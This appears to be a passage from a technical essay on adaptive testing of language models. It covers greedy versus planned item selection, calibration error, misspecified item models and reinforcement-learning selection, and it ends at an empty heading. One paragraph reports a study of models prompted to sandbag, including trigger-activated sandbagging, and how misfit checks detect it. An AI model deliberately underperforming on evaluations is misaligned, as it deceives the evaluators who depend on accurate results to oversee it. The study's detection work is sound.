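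Another way to build the set is to begin with the whole bank and repeatedly remove the item that matters least. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk, 2020) discusses this approach for Bayesian experiments, where the loss from each removal is measured in information. In the formatting example, removing C from the full set hardly changes the error, but removing A or B would increase it greatly. The evaluator therefore removes C, then D, and is left with A and B. Removal also finds the two pure items in the first example. It works in both cases because each item is valued while its partners are still in the set. It isn't guaranteed to find the best set in general, and an adaptive test can't use it to choose items one by one because the test begins with no answers.

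A small change to the greedy criterion also solves this example. With a weighted criterion like Lee and Li's, the greedy rule chooses A and B if formatting has a weight above about 0.002, because the variance of formatting is so large that even a tiny weight makes it worth reducing.

### The same problem in a forty-item test

The extreme numbers make the example easy to calculate, but the problem also occurs with moderate ones. Suppose formatting has a variance of 9, and the bank contains 40 direct items for θ, 40 mixed items and 40 formatting items. The direct items have a noise variance of 8, and the others have a noise variance of 1.

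Until the evaluator learns more about formatting, a mixed item measures θ with a noise variance of 1 + 9 = 10. A direct item is slightly better, with a noise variance of 8. Direct items give no information about formatting, so this comparison never changes, and the greedy rule chooses a direct item all 40 times. The final variance is 1/(1 + 40/8), or 0.167.

The best fixed set has 20 mixed items and 20 formatting items and leaves a variance of 0.091. A random set with about equal numbers of all three kinds leaves about 0.108. The greedy test therefore leaves 84% more variance than the best fixed set and about 55% more than the random one. Adding more direct items to the bank would not help, because the greedy rule would not choose a mixed item until the direct ones ran out, even in a longer test.

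This failure does not contradict the long-run results for greedy A-optimality in the previous section, because those results require every ability to have some weight, and formatting has none here.

### Tests that are useful only together

Golovin and colleagues construct a case in which the disadvantage of greedy selection grows without limit. Their goal is to identify something with certainty using as few tests as possible. Suppose a machine has one of 32 equally likely faults, numbered from 0 to 31, and a hidden switch that is on or off with equal probability. The engineer wants to know only the fault. These tests are available:

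- One test reveals the position of the switch.
- Five tests each report one binary digit of the fault's number, but the report is reversed when the switch is off.
- Thirty-two tests each check for one particular fault.

The position of the switch gives no information about the fault. Neither does a digit test on its own, because the report is as likely to be reversed as not. Checking for one particular fault gives 0.20 bits. A greedy rule that maximises information about the fault therefore checks the faults one by one and needs about 16 tests on average. A fixed set of six tests, made up of the switch test and the five digit tests, always identifies the fault. With 1,024 faults, the greedy rule needs about 512 tests on average, while the fixed set needs 11.

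The efficient solution uses the same tests whatever the results, so it is a fixed test set. The engineer needs each result only to interpret the others. Better feedback would not help the greedy rule, because the rule never selects the tests that would make the others valuable.

Counting information about the switch would solve this problem, since the switch test would then be worth a full bit. But counting all information can fail too. Another of Golovin and colleagues' examples has n equally likely possibilities and a separate test for each, and the experimenter wants to know only whether the last possibility is true. The test for that possibility settles the question immediately. But all the tests give the same amount of information about which possibility is true, so a rule that counts all of this information may choose the decisive test last and need n/2 tests on average. For a capability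 test, this is a reason to give nuisance abilities a small weight, rather than none or the same weight as the target.

Greedy rules can also do badly on less artificial problems. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between pairs of lotteries, and tried to identify which of four economic theories described each person. The simulated answers came from the same statistical model that the selection rules used. With the parameters of the theories fixed, three greedy rules identified the right theory significantly less often than random selection did, while maximising information about the theory did better than random selection. One of the three rules chose the test with the largest expected reduction in loss, which corresponds to minimising error one step ahead. When the loss depends only on whether the final guess is right, a single answer often cannot change the best guess, so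 many useful tests probably appeared worthless under this rule. Squared error is less vulnerable to this problem, because most answers move an estimate at least slightly.

### When feedback itself misleads

In the examples so far, greedy selection fails because it doesn't plan ahead, and seeing the answers doesn't make its choices worse. But feedback can also hurt a greedy rule, as an analogy from marketing shows. *Adaptive Greedy versus Non-adaptive Greedy for Influence Maximization* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2019) studies a company that gives free products to a few people in a social network, hoping that adoption will spread. The adaptive greedy method observes who adopts the product after each gift before choosing the next person. The non-adaptive method chooses everyone in advance, each time adding the person with the largest expected effect.

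They prove that the adaptive method can achieve as little as 63% of the adoptions that the non-adaptive method achieves, but never less. Suppose that after the first gift, either method can continue with one of two groups, and the first group would reach more people in total. The best opening choices in the two groups have nearly the same immediate value. The first gift has a small chance of also winning over one extra person, whom the second group's opening choice would reach too. The non-adaptive method averages over this chance, which makes the first group look slightly better, so it chooses that group. The adaptive method usually observes that the extra person did not adopt, which makes the second group look slightly better. Once it has chosen that group's first member, the remaining members are the best choices at every later step. In their construction with 40 gifts, the adaptive method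 achieves as little as about 65% of the non-adaptive result.

The information is correct, and a planner would use it properly. The greedy rule overreacts to it because the rule compares only immediate gains, and a tiny difference between those gains determines all its later choices.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also prove that the adaptive method can do better than the non-adaptive one by an arbitrarily large factor in some networks where the company sees the full spread after each gift. They recommend the adaptive method, along with a more cautious version that never does worse than the non-adaptive one.

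These numbers do not apply to capability tests. The 63% limit depends on the number of adoptions having diminishing returns after any feedback, and neither information about ability nor squared error has this property in general. But greedy selection can make the same kind of mistake in a test. One early answer could determine which of two almost equally valuable items is chosen, and that item could then lead the greedy rule to choose a less useful set of later items.

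### A sensor that has to move

Huan and Marzouk compared greedy selection with planning on a problem where the answers do matter. A vehicle takes two measurements of a chemical plume to locate its source. The air is calm during the first measurement, and then a known wind carries the plume 10 units to the right. The reward is the information gained about the source, minus a penalty of 0.1 times the square of each distance moved and a fixed penalty for each measurement.

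The plume usually begins to the left of the vehicle. Under the greedy policy, the vehicle moves left to get the best first measurement, then has to follow the plume to the right. Under the planned policy, it usually moves right from the start, so it is well placed when the plume arrives. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average reward was 0.07 for the greedy policy and 0.15 for the planned one, each with a standard error of 0.02.

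Much of the difference comes from the penalty for movement. Chasing the plume incurs a large penalty because the penalty rises with the square of the distance: one move of 3 units adds 0.9, while two moves of 1.5 units add 0.45 in total. The vehicle can also move at most 3 units at a time, so a move in the wrong direction limits where it can take the second measurement. In an ordinary item bank, giving one question does not increase the penalty for another or make another unavailable.

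The planned policy in this comparison was adaptive, so the result shows the value of planning, not that a fixed design is better. A fixed design could also anticipate the wind, but Huan and Marzouk do not report its reward for this case. They report one for a second case, where feedback matters more. There the vehicle also has a precise sensor, which it may use only if the variance of the source's location is below 3, and the prior variance is 4. The planned adaptive policy moves left first, despite a larger movement penalty, to get a more informative measurement and qualify for the precise sensor. It qualified in about 55% of runs and had an average reward of 0.26, compared with 8% and 0.15 for the best fixed design.

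### How likely these conditions are in a large item bank

In the worked examples, the greedy rule did worse than a fixed set because the answers were little or no help in choosing later items and because the best single item was not in the best set. In the first example, the items were also very precise and had no substitutes. Large banks of right-or-wrong items differ on several of these points.

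Answers usually help the evaluator choose how difficult the next item should be. When the prior is wide and item difficulties vary, the gain from matching difficulty could easily outweigh a small loss from poor planning. But adaptivity may matter less than expected on standard test problems for experimental design. In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) compared recent methods under the same conditions and found that a well-tuned fixed design was surprisingly strong on several popular tasks. They take this as a sign that those tasks distinguish poorly between strategies.

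Single right-or-wrong answers are also much less precise than the scores in the first example. An item with a loading of 1.5 and a success probability of one half has a weight of 0.25, which gives a precision of 0.56 rather than 4. With this precision for the pure items and 10% more for the mixed one, the greedy pair has only 6% more error than the best pair when the capabilities are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.6 and equal precisions, the greedy pair is best, with an error of 1.06 compared with 1.17 for the two pure items. One noisy answer leaves most of the uncertainty about the common part, so a second item that also measures it is still useful. Mussmann's bound shows the same tendency, because less precise items have less leverage. About seven of these right-or-wrong items are needed for a combined precision of 4, so the first example is closer to a test in which each "item"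 is a whole benchmark with an average score.

With substitutes available, the greedy rule's later choices can make up for its early ones. If the bank in the uncorrelated example contained many copies of each item, the greedy set would have 43% more error than the best set after two items, 9% more after four, 4% more after six and 1% more after ten. After three or five items, it would be the best set. Exact copies are rare, but a bank with hundreds of items for a few capabilities should contain many near-substitutes. There may still be too few if only a handful of items measure one capability well.

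Small violations of diminishing returns are common and mostly harmless. *An Improved Greedy Algorithm for Subset Selection in Linear Estimation* (2022) gives an example with noisy measurements along a line. One extra measurement lowers the variance of the target by 0.1021 if the experimenter already has one other measurement, and by 0.1025 if they already have two. A difference of 0.4% will rarely change which item the greedy rule selects.

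The nuisance problem is more serious because a larger bank does not remove it. The forty-item example had plenty of substitutes and moderate precision, yet the greedy rule still yielded no information about formatting. This can happen when models differ greatly in a skill that is not the target, the most discriminating items depend on that skill, and the items that avoid it are weak but not useless. Formatting, reading long instructions, using a particular tool and willingness to answer a sensitive question could all cause this problem. Giving some weight in the criterion to every ability that affects the answers removes most of the danger.

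An evaluator who gives such an ability no weight can check the bank before testing. For each pair of items, they compare the reduction in error from giving both with the sum of the reductions from giving each alone. A bank of 500 items has 124,750 pairs, so the calculation is quick. In the forty-item example, a mixed item alone lowers the variance of θ by 0.09 and a formatting item alone doesn't lower it, but together they lower it by 0.34. The check can miss combinations that help only with three or more items, such as the switch and digit tests when there are many faults.

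## When the item model is wrong

The comparisons so far assumed that the item response model was exactly right. In practice, its loadings and difficulties are estimated from a limited number of earlier AI models, and its formula is a simplification. A rule that picks the best-looking items in the bank tends to favor those whose estimation errors make them look better than they are.

### How selection magnifies calibration error

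Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, all with a true discrimination of 1, and calibration estimates each one with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.3. The 20 highest estimates average about 1.73. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the evaluator overstates the information from these 20 items by a factor of about three and understates the standard error by a factor of about 1.7. For 20 items drawn at random, the evaluator would overstate the information by only 9% on average.

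Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, treat adaptive testing as a case of choosing the best subset of random variables, where estimation errors usually have this effect. The effect grows as the bank gets larger relative to the test. The best-looking 20 items out of 100 would average only 1.42, and the evaluator would overstate their information by a factor of two instead of three.

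This example is extreme because all the items are equally good, so their ranking is due entirely to chance. If the true discriminations also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the top 20 of 1,000 items would have an average estimate of 2.03 and a true average of 1.51. The evaluator would overstate these items' information by a factor of about 1.8, and therefore overstate the test's precision. Selection would still be worthwhile, because the selected items would provide about twice as much information as random ones.

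Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations based on an English grammar test. They calibrated banks of 197 and 788 items on 500 or 1,000 simulated people, then gave adaptive tests of 20 items. With the larger bank and the smaller calibration sample, more than 90% of the items given at some middle ability levels had overestimated discriminations. Over a broad range of abilities, estimates of the tests' information were 12–24% too high after calibration on 1,000 people and about 30% too high after calibration on 500. Tests with randomly selected items had much less of this problem. People who evaluate language models often have far fewer than 500 models for calibration.

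The true error of the ability estimates hardly changed in the middle of the range, probably because an adaptive test finds the difficulty at which a person answers about half the items correctly, and this point does not depend much on the discriminations. But in a simulation in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019), errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 for discrimination and 0.3 for difficulty raised the true error of a 20-item adaptive test by 6–17%.

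Tests of several abilities may have the same problem. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, a study of a health questionnaire, reports a correlation of 0.82 between the items' estimated discriminations and their standard errors. The items that a selection rule prefers therefore also had the least certain discrimination estimates.

### Random, optimised and adaptive sets

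A random sample of a benchmark gives an unbiased estimate of the benchmark's average score, even if the item response model is wrong. The evaluator needs only the percentage of correct answers, with each subject weighted by its size if the sample is stratified. If the evaluator instead converts the answers into a capability vector, errors in the item properties affect the result, but random selection does not magnify them.

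Optimising a fixed test set favours items whose information is overestimated, just as adaptive selection does. Veldkamp and Verschoor describe a simulation in which a computer chose the ten items that appeared most informative from a bank of 100 with identical true properties. The estimated information of those ten was 20% too high, even though each item's discrimination had a true value of 1.4 and was estimated with a standard error of only 0.05.

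An optimised fixed set gives every AI model the same items, which means that many errors in the item model affect all the AI models similarly. Suppose every item in the set has difficulty 0, and the evaluator believes that the discriminations are 1.73 when they are really 1. An AI model with a true ability of 1 answers 73% of the items correctly, and without a prior the evaluator estimates its ability as 0.58. One with a true ability of −1 gets an estimate of −0.58. The evaluator underestimates the gap between the two but ranks them correctly.

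In an adaptive test, miscalibrated items can bias ability estimates by different amounts for different models. Suppose calibration makes the items from one source look 0.5 units easier than they are. If a strong model gets half its items from that source, its estimated ability falls by about 0.25. A weaker model that gets none of them is unaffected, so the estimated difference between the two models is off by about 0.25. On a fixed set, both estimates would fall by roughly the same amount.

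Independent errors in item difficulty matter much less here because they average out. If each difficulty has an error of 0.3 and two models answer separate sets of 20 items, these errors shift the estimated difference between the models' abilities by about 0.1. Random variation in the answers gives each ability estimate a standard error of about 0.45. The main risk to comparisons is therefore an error shared by many items that only some models receive.

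### When the formula itself is wrong

More calibration data cannot correct an item model that leaves out something important, such as a second ability. Suppose a benchmark consists of 80% recall items and 20% reasoning items, and the evaluator fits a single ability to both. If the reasoning items have higher loadings, an adaptive test may choose only those. An AI model that solves 80% of recall items and 40% of reasoning items has a true average of 72%, but such a test measures only its reasoning and so underestimates its recall. Giving more reasoning items makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Random sets contain the two kinds of item in the benchmark's proportions on average, so their average score is 72%.

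*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies active learning bias, in which a statistical model trained on selected observations predicts worse over the whole range of interest than the best version of the same model would. In the paper's first simulations, the true relationship was a curve. When the fitted model was also a curve, adaptive selection learned faster than random sampling, and both reached the same accuracy. When the fitted model was a straight line, adaptive selection ended up less accurate than random sampling, because it had chosen observations that were informative only if the true relationship was a straight line.

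In these simulations, as with the graded scores in the previous section, the best next observation did not depend on earlier results. A fixed design optimised for the same wrong model would therefore have the same bias. The bias comes from choosing an unrepresentative set of observations, whether or not the evaluator uses earlier results to choose them.

Sloman and colleagues found the same problem where feedback does matter, in simulated choices between gambles. They fitted expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, to simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes actual choices better. Over 100 questions, adaptive selection led to systematically worse predictions than random selection. In both settings, the bias tended to be larger the further the assumed model was from the truth.

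### Early wrong turns and faulty items

An unlucky first answer can make an adaptive test choose items of the wrong difficulty. If the ability estimate is two units too low, the AI model has an 88% chance of solving an item with a loading of 1 matched to that estimate. The item then provides only 42% as much information as one matched to the model's true ability. If the item response model is right, each answer still updates the posterior correctly and the test gradually recovers, but a short test may end before it does.

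A misleading answer throws the ability estimate off further when the evaluator overestimates the item's discrimination. With a standard normal prior, a wrong answer to an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 should lower the estimate by 0.41. If the evaluator believes the discrimination is 1.73, the estimate falls by 0.57 instead.

Failures unrelated to ability can have an even larger effect. Under the logistic formula, a model at θ = 2 should fail an item with difficulty −2 and discrimination 1.5 only once in about 400 attempts. If formatting errors also cause it to fail 3% of all items regardless of difficulty, it will fail this item about 13 times as often as the formula predicts. The evaluator will then treat a formatting error as strong evidence of low ability.

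In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) build several precautions into their system, ATLAS. The test starts at the middle of the ability scale, uses a prior to stabilize early estimates, and gives at least 30 items. After the first item, ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, so it depends less on a particular kind of item. These precautions make the test somewhat less efficient, since a model whose ability is already clear must still finish the 30 items.

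Adaptive tests that select for high discrimination avoid some mislabelled items, whereas a random sample includes them at about the rate they occur in the item pool. Capable models' answers tend not to match a wrong label, which lowers the item's estimated discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found many wrong labels among low-discrimination items.

Contaminated items, whose answers appeared in a model's training data, are harder to avoid. If newer models are both stronger and more likely to have seen an item, that item will separate strong from weak models very well in the calibration data, and the selection rule may be more likely to choose it. The test would then underestimate a new model that hasn't seen the item and overestimate a weak model that has memorised it. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues,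 2026) reduces this risk by using a private medical item bank, but outsiders can't inspect that bank for mistakes.

### Related items and repeated attempts

Items from the same source often share more than the capabilities included in the item response model. For example, five questions about one long document all depend on whether the AI understood that document. If answers within each such group have a correlation of 0.2 after accounting for ability, 40 items in eight groups of five are worth about 40/(1 + 4 × 0.2) = 22 independent items. An evaluator who counts them as 40 understates the standard error by a factor of 1.34.

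An adaptive test can make this worse by choosing many items from one source. Items from a good source are likely to have similar loadings and difficulties, so several may rank near the top together. The evaluator can limit the number of items per source or add an ability for each source to the item response model. A limit may exclude some of the best items, and the extra abilities require more calibration data.

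*The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing* describes an item-cloning model for items made from a common template. The model treats each variant's properties as draws from a distribution around a parent item, so variants can share calibration data without the assumption that they are identical. But if an AI system has learned the template, its answers to the variants still won't be independent.

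Repeated attempts at one item are an extreme case of dependence. They show how reliably a model solves that item, but they give little evidence about its ability on other items. Suppose a model's average success rate is one half, and its success probability varies between items with a variance of 0.15. A single attempt adds random variation with an average variance of 0.10. With items drawn at random from a large benchmark, the standard errors of the estimated average are:

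| Test | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, one attempt each | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 items, ten attempts each | 400 | 6.3 points |
| 400 items, one attempt each | 400 | 2.5 points |

An evaluator who treats ten attempts at each of 40 items as 400 independent answers would report a standard error of about 2.5 points instead of 6.3. The item response model therefore needs a separate term for how much better or worse the AI being tested does on each item than its abilities predict. Without that term, a greedy rule that allows repeats may keep choosing the same excellent item. Lee and Li's results for reusable item types apply to new items with the same properties, not to repeats of a single item.

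### New models unlike the old ones

If a new model is stronger than every calibration model, the test depends on the hardest items, whose difficulties are the least certain. If only two of 65 calibration models solved an item, the log-odds of success have a standard error of about 0.72, compared with 0.25 for an item that half of them solved. The prior also pulls down the estimate of the new model's ability. With a standard normal prior and 40 perfectly matched items with loadings of 1, a model at θ = 3 gets an average estimate of about 2.7.

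Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested eleven ways to predict a model's average score on a benchmark from at most 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They ran the test first with models split at random into training and test groups, and then with the weakest half for training and the strongest 30% for testing. The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points for five of the methods.

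| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response model combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression on a random sample was among the best methods for models similar to those used to fit it, but among the worst for stronger models, because the relationship between item results and total scores among weak models did not hold for strong ones. Most of the error was bias rather than random variation, so extra items barely helped. The item response methods held up much better, although they too did slightly worse than the plain random average.

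All of these methods use fixed sets, so their results apply only indirectly to adaptive tests. The results also concern benchmark averages rather than separate capabilities. But an adaptive test relies on earlier models in the same way, and it also uses them to decide which items a new model receives.

The last method in the table uses earlier models but remains reliable when they are a poor guide. It predicts the new model's result on every item, then calculates

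estimate = sample average + share of items untested × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items).

Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. If the average prediction is 58% for the tested items and 55% for the rest, the sample was probably a little too easy. Since 95% of the items are untested, the correction is 0.95 × (−3) points, which gives an estimate of 57.15%. If the predictions are all too high by the same amount, the error cancels. This method beat the plain average of the random items on 18 of 19 benchmarks for stronger models, though its average advantage was only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200.

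Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that a random sample twice as large would do better than any of the other methods, even for similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where the error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.9 with regression on 50.

Evidence on whether item properties carry over to new models is mixed. Li, Tang and colleagues held out whole model families, tested newer models, and report that the item properties transferred "reasonably well". Zheng and colleagues gave 38 language models a test calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. The adaptive estimates correlated at 0.988 with estimates from the full item bank. However, both sets of estimates use the human item properties, so their agreement doesn't show that those properties are right for language models. Zheng and colleagues also checked for dependence between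 items in the human data only.

### Remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to shrink the estimates during calibration, before selecting any items. In the example with 1,000 identical items, ideal shrinkage would return every estimate to 1 and remove the overstatement completely. A prior that fits the bank badly will remove only part of it. Olea and colleagues used a prior in calibration, and their adaptive tests still overstated the information.

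The evaluator can also account for the remaining uncertainty about item properties during the test. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, compared three ways of doing this and found that a fully Bayesian method was clearly the most accurate. It stores many plausible values for each item's properties and draws from them at every update, instead of using a single estimate. Fink and colleagues cite an earlier version that took 0.015 seconds between items, so speed may not be a problem. The main drawback is that an existing test system needs restructuring. The method also depends on good shrinkage, because plausible values centred on an inflated estimate are inflated too.

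Avoiding uncertain items seems to help less. In one of Veldkamp and Verschoor's simulations, discounting the information of uncertain items reduced the extra error from 6–17% to 5–9%. In another, none of the five protective methods was more accurate than ordinary selection at any test length. The most cautious method, which assumed the maximum error for every item, was the least accurate. Its error after 40 items was 0.63, compared with 0.57 for ordinary selection.

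Assuming more random variation in the answers also gives some protection against a wrong formula. When Sloman and colleagues assumed ten times the noise in their curve-fitting simulations, the active learning bias disappeared. It nearly disappeared when they kept the original selection of observations and changed only the noise used in the analysis, so the benefit came almost entirely from more cautious inference, which a fixed test could use too. However, assuming more noise weakens the conclusions. For example, if an evaluator multiplies all loadings by 0.8 and the original loadings were right, the reported standard error will be about 25% too large before any prior is applied.

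Another approach is to calibrate the bank twice on separate groups of models, using one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score them. Chance errors in the first calibration then don't affect the second. In the 1,000-item example, the 20 chosen items would average about 1 in the second calibration. But each calibration would use only half the models, so the errors in the estimated item properties would be about 1.4 times as large.

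Choosing some of the test items at random provides evidence that does not depend on the selection rule. If selected items give twice as much information as random ones, replacing ten of the 40 items in a test with random ones lowers the total information by 12.5% and raises the standard error by about 7%. Ten random items are too few to check one model's average score, because the standard error of the average on those items is about 16 points. But across 20 models, the evaluator has 200 random answers to compare with the predicted success rates. The random items can also supply the correction used by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, although with ten items the result would be very imprecise.

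Olea and colleagues tested a related method that chooses items almost at random at first and gradually gives more weight to information. It reduced the use of overrated items by about 5–10% at most ability levels with no loss of accuracy, and they consider it a good alternative. Matching items only on difficulty almost eliminated the overstatement but greatly increased the true error, because it ignored real differences in discrimination.

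Misfit checks compare a language model's answers with what the item response model predicts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested them on language models they had prompted to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the checks detected 90% of cases where the sandbagging was limited to certain categories of item and 97% of cases where a trigger set it off. They worked less well when a model underperformed on everything, because its answers then resembled those of a weaker model. Comparing the model's ability with earlier records detected 84% of these cases with 40 items. A 10% false-alarm rate also means that about five of every 50 honest models would need further investigation.

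The evaluator can also compare several prediction methods. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses disagreement between methods as one sign that a predicted benchmark score may be unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that the score is reliable, because methods trained on results from the same earlier models can all make the same mistake.

Recalibration is the most direct remedy when new models differ from the old ones. If each new calibration model has to answer all 500 items in the bank, that takes as many answers as 12.5 tests of 40 items. Reusing answers from adaptive tests requires less testing, but these answers provide little information about discrimination. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success whatever the item's discrimination, so its answer doesn't help estimate the discrimination. For an item of average difficulty with a true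 loading of 1, if the models that receive it have abilities spread evenly within half a unit of its difficulty, each answer gives on average only about 14% as much information about the loading as an answer from a model drawn from the full standard normal distribution.

Answers collected during adaptive testing are more useful for detecting changes in difficulty. Glas's *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment* reports simulations in which three statistical tests had moderate to good power to detect shifts in difficulty and guessing. An evaluator could run these statistical tests on routine results to decide when to recalibrate. The evaluator could also keep the discrimination estimates up to date by giving some items to models whose abilities are well above and below the items' difficulty.

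## Planning beyond the next item

Greedy selection can miss items that are valuable only in combination, because it scores each item on its own. An evaluator who trusts the item response model can correct this in several ways. The easiest is to start with a few fixed items, and the hardest is to train a neural network to choose every item.

### A fixed starting set

The evaluator can choose the first few items in advance so that together they depend on every ability in the item response model, then select greedily. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, describes adaptive selection for language models as already starting from a small set of items, so this remedy may only require choosing that set better. A prior removes the mathematical need for a starting set, but it does not improve the measurement of a neglected ability.

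Planning a single item can be enough to correct the greedy rule. In the earlier forty-item example, the rule never measured formatting and left θ with a variance of 0.167. If the evaluator begins with one formatting item, the variance of formatting falls from 9 to 0.9. A mixed item then measures θ with a noise variance of 1.9 instead of 10, much lower than a direct item's 8. The greedy rule now picks mixed items, and their answers make further formatting items useful. It ends with 20 items of each of these two types and a variance of 0.091 for θ, the same as the best fixed set.

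The starting items cannot match the model's level, so the test loses some precision. If six starting items each give half as much information as a well-matched item, a 40-item test loses the equivalent of three items, which raises the standard error by about 4%. Items with moderate loadings suit this stage because an item with a very high loading is informative only near its own difficulty. Li and colleagues note that researchers in adaptive testing recommend saving high-loading items for later, whereas greedy rules tend to use them first.

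A starting set does not fix every problem with greedy selection. In Mussmann's construction, the greedy rule chooses pure items that cover all four capabilities, but this still does far worse than choosing the four mixed items.

### Looking two items ahead

Full planning scores each item with the recursion that defined the best adaptive policy in the first section, known as the Bellman equation. With r items left, the score is

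Qᵣ(posterior, item) = P(right) × Vᵣ₋₁(posterior after a right answer) + P(wrong) × Vᵣ₋₁(posterior after a wrong answer),

where Vᵣ₋₁ is again the smallest expected error that the evaluator can reach with the remaining items. In words, the value of an item now depends on the best that the evaluator can do after each possible answer. Huan and Marzouk use a more general form that adds a reward or cost at each step, such as the price of running an experiment.

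Two-step lookahead applies the equation as if only two items were left. With 1,000 right-or-wrong items, greedy selection evaluates 1,000 candidates. Two-step lookahead considers the two posteriors each candidate could lead to and the 999 possible next items for each posterior, which makes 1,000 × 2 × 999, or about two million, evaluations. Three-step lookahead requires about four billion. At ten million evaluations per second, two-step lookahead would take 0.2 seconds and three-step lookahead nearly seven minutes.

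Looking two steps ahead is enough to find complementary pairs. At the start of the forty-item example, two direct items would lower the variance of θ from 1 to 0.80, while a mixed item and a formatting item would lower it to 0.66. Searching only the 50 items with the best one-step scores would save time, but it would exclude the formatting items that lookahead is meant to find, because their one-step scores are zero at the start. Like the earlier check of item pairs, a two-step search can still miss larger complementary groups.

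Most of the evidence on two-step lookahead comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest value of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2019) reviews this work and reports that looking two steps ahead generally does better than looking one step ahead, but takes a lot of computation even for functions of a few variables.

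### Replanning the rest of the test after every answer

Jiang and colleagues propose a cheaper way to plan for the whole budget:

1. Find the best fixed set for all the remaining items, given the current posterior.
2. Give one item from that set.
3. Update the posterior and repeat with one item fewer.

The plan in step 1 does not let later choices depend on later answers, so it has no branches to work through. This also makes it too pessimistic, because an adaptive test can always do at least as well as the plan predicts.

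If the item response model and prior are right, replanning is also at least as accurate on average as the best fixed set of the same size, which greedy selection cannot guarantee. Suppose the evaluator starts with the best fixed set of 40 items. After the first answer, the evaluator could still give the other 39, and the expected error would be that of the fixed set. Replanning replaces some of those items only when that lowers the expected error, given the answer. The same holds after every later answer.

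In practice the evaluator can find only an approximately best set, but the argument still holds if each search starts from the rest of the old plan and accepts only swaps that lower the expected error. With a bank of 500 items and 1,000 draws from the posterior, one round of swaps before each of the last 39 items takes about 360 million small matrix calculations in total. That is about 20 times as many as a single round before the test, but still manageable. A typical plan begins with a wide range of difficulties. If the model gets the first few items right, the evaluator swaps easy items for hard ones but keeps those needed to measure formatting.

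Which planned item to give first matters somewhat. Jiang and colleagues found that taking the item with the highest immediate value worked about as well as drawing one with probability proportional to that value, and both worked better than giving every planned item an equal chance. They also warn against always planning to the end of the budget. The statistical model is never exactly right, so planning too far ahead can make the results worse.

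The method did better than one-step rules in Bayesian optimisation and in estimating integrals, and took only slightly longer to run. It did at least as well as earlier planning methods and was orders of magnitude faster. Neither task is a test of abilities, so the size of the gain may be different in ability testing.

Psychometricians have used a similar procedure, the shadow test, since the 1990s. Before each item, a computer assembles a complete test that includes the items already given, meets all the content rules, such as a minimum number of geometry questions, and is as informative as possible at the current ability estimate. The person then gets the most informative unused item in that test. The main purpose is to satisfy the rules without running out of suitable items near the end. For a single ability and no content rules, the shadow test would make the same choices as greedy selection,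 because the items' information at a given ability adds up. With several capabilities, the informativeness of a set of items is not a simple sum of item scores, so planning the whole set can change the choice even without content rules.

### Learning a policy from simulated tests

Li and colleagues do the planning before the test begins. Their system, Deep CAT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The parts of an adaptive test correspond to the parts of a reinforcement learning problem:

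- The state is the current posterior. A neural network receives the loadings, difficulty and answer of every item given so far, along with a summary of the predicted success probability on each item in the bank.
- The action is the choice of an unused item.
- The reward is −1 after each item that leaves any wanted ability with a variance above 0.16, and 0 after the item that brings them all down to that level. The test then ends, so the policy with the highest reward is the one that needs the fewest items.

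For every item in the bank, the network estimates the total future reward from giving that item next. These estimates should satisfy a version of the Bellman equation,

Q(posterior, item) = average of [reward + 0.95 × highest Q available after the answer].

The factor of 0.95 makes distant rewards count slightly less. To train the network, the computer repeats four steps over 80,000 simulated tests:

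1. Draw the abilities of an imaginary examinee from the prior.
2. Choose an item. The computer chooses at random 99% of the time at first, and 1% of the time by the end. Otherwise it takes the item with the highest Q.
3. Draw an answer from the item response model, update the posterior and record the reward.
4. Adjust the network so that its estimates for a sample of recorded steps come closer to satisfying the equation.

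The equation takes the highest of many uncertain estimates, and the highest is often too high by luck. Overrated items cause the same problem in greedy selection. Li and colleagues reduce it with double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next item and an older copy of that network estimates the item's value. The two copies are less likely to overrate the same item.

Li and colleagues trained the network for about 30 hours for their main simulation. The trained network then selected each item in 0.06 seconds on average, slightly faster than greedy mutual information.

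### How much greedy selection loses

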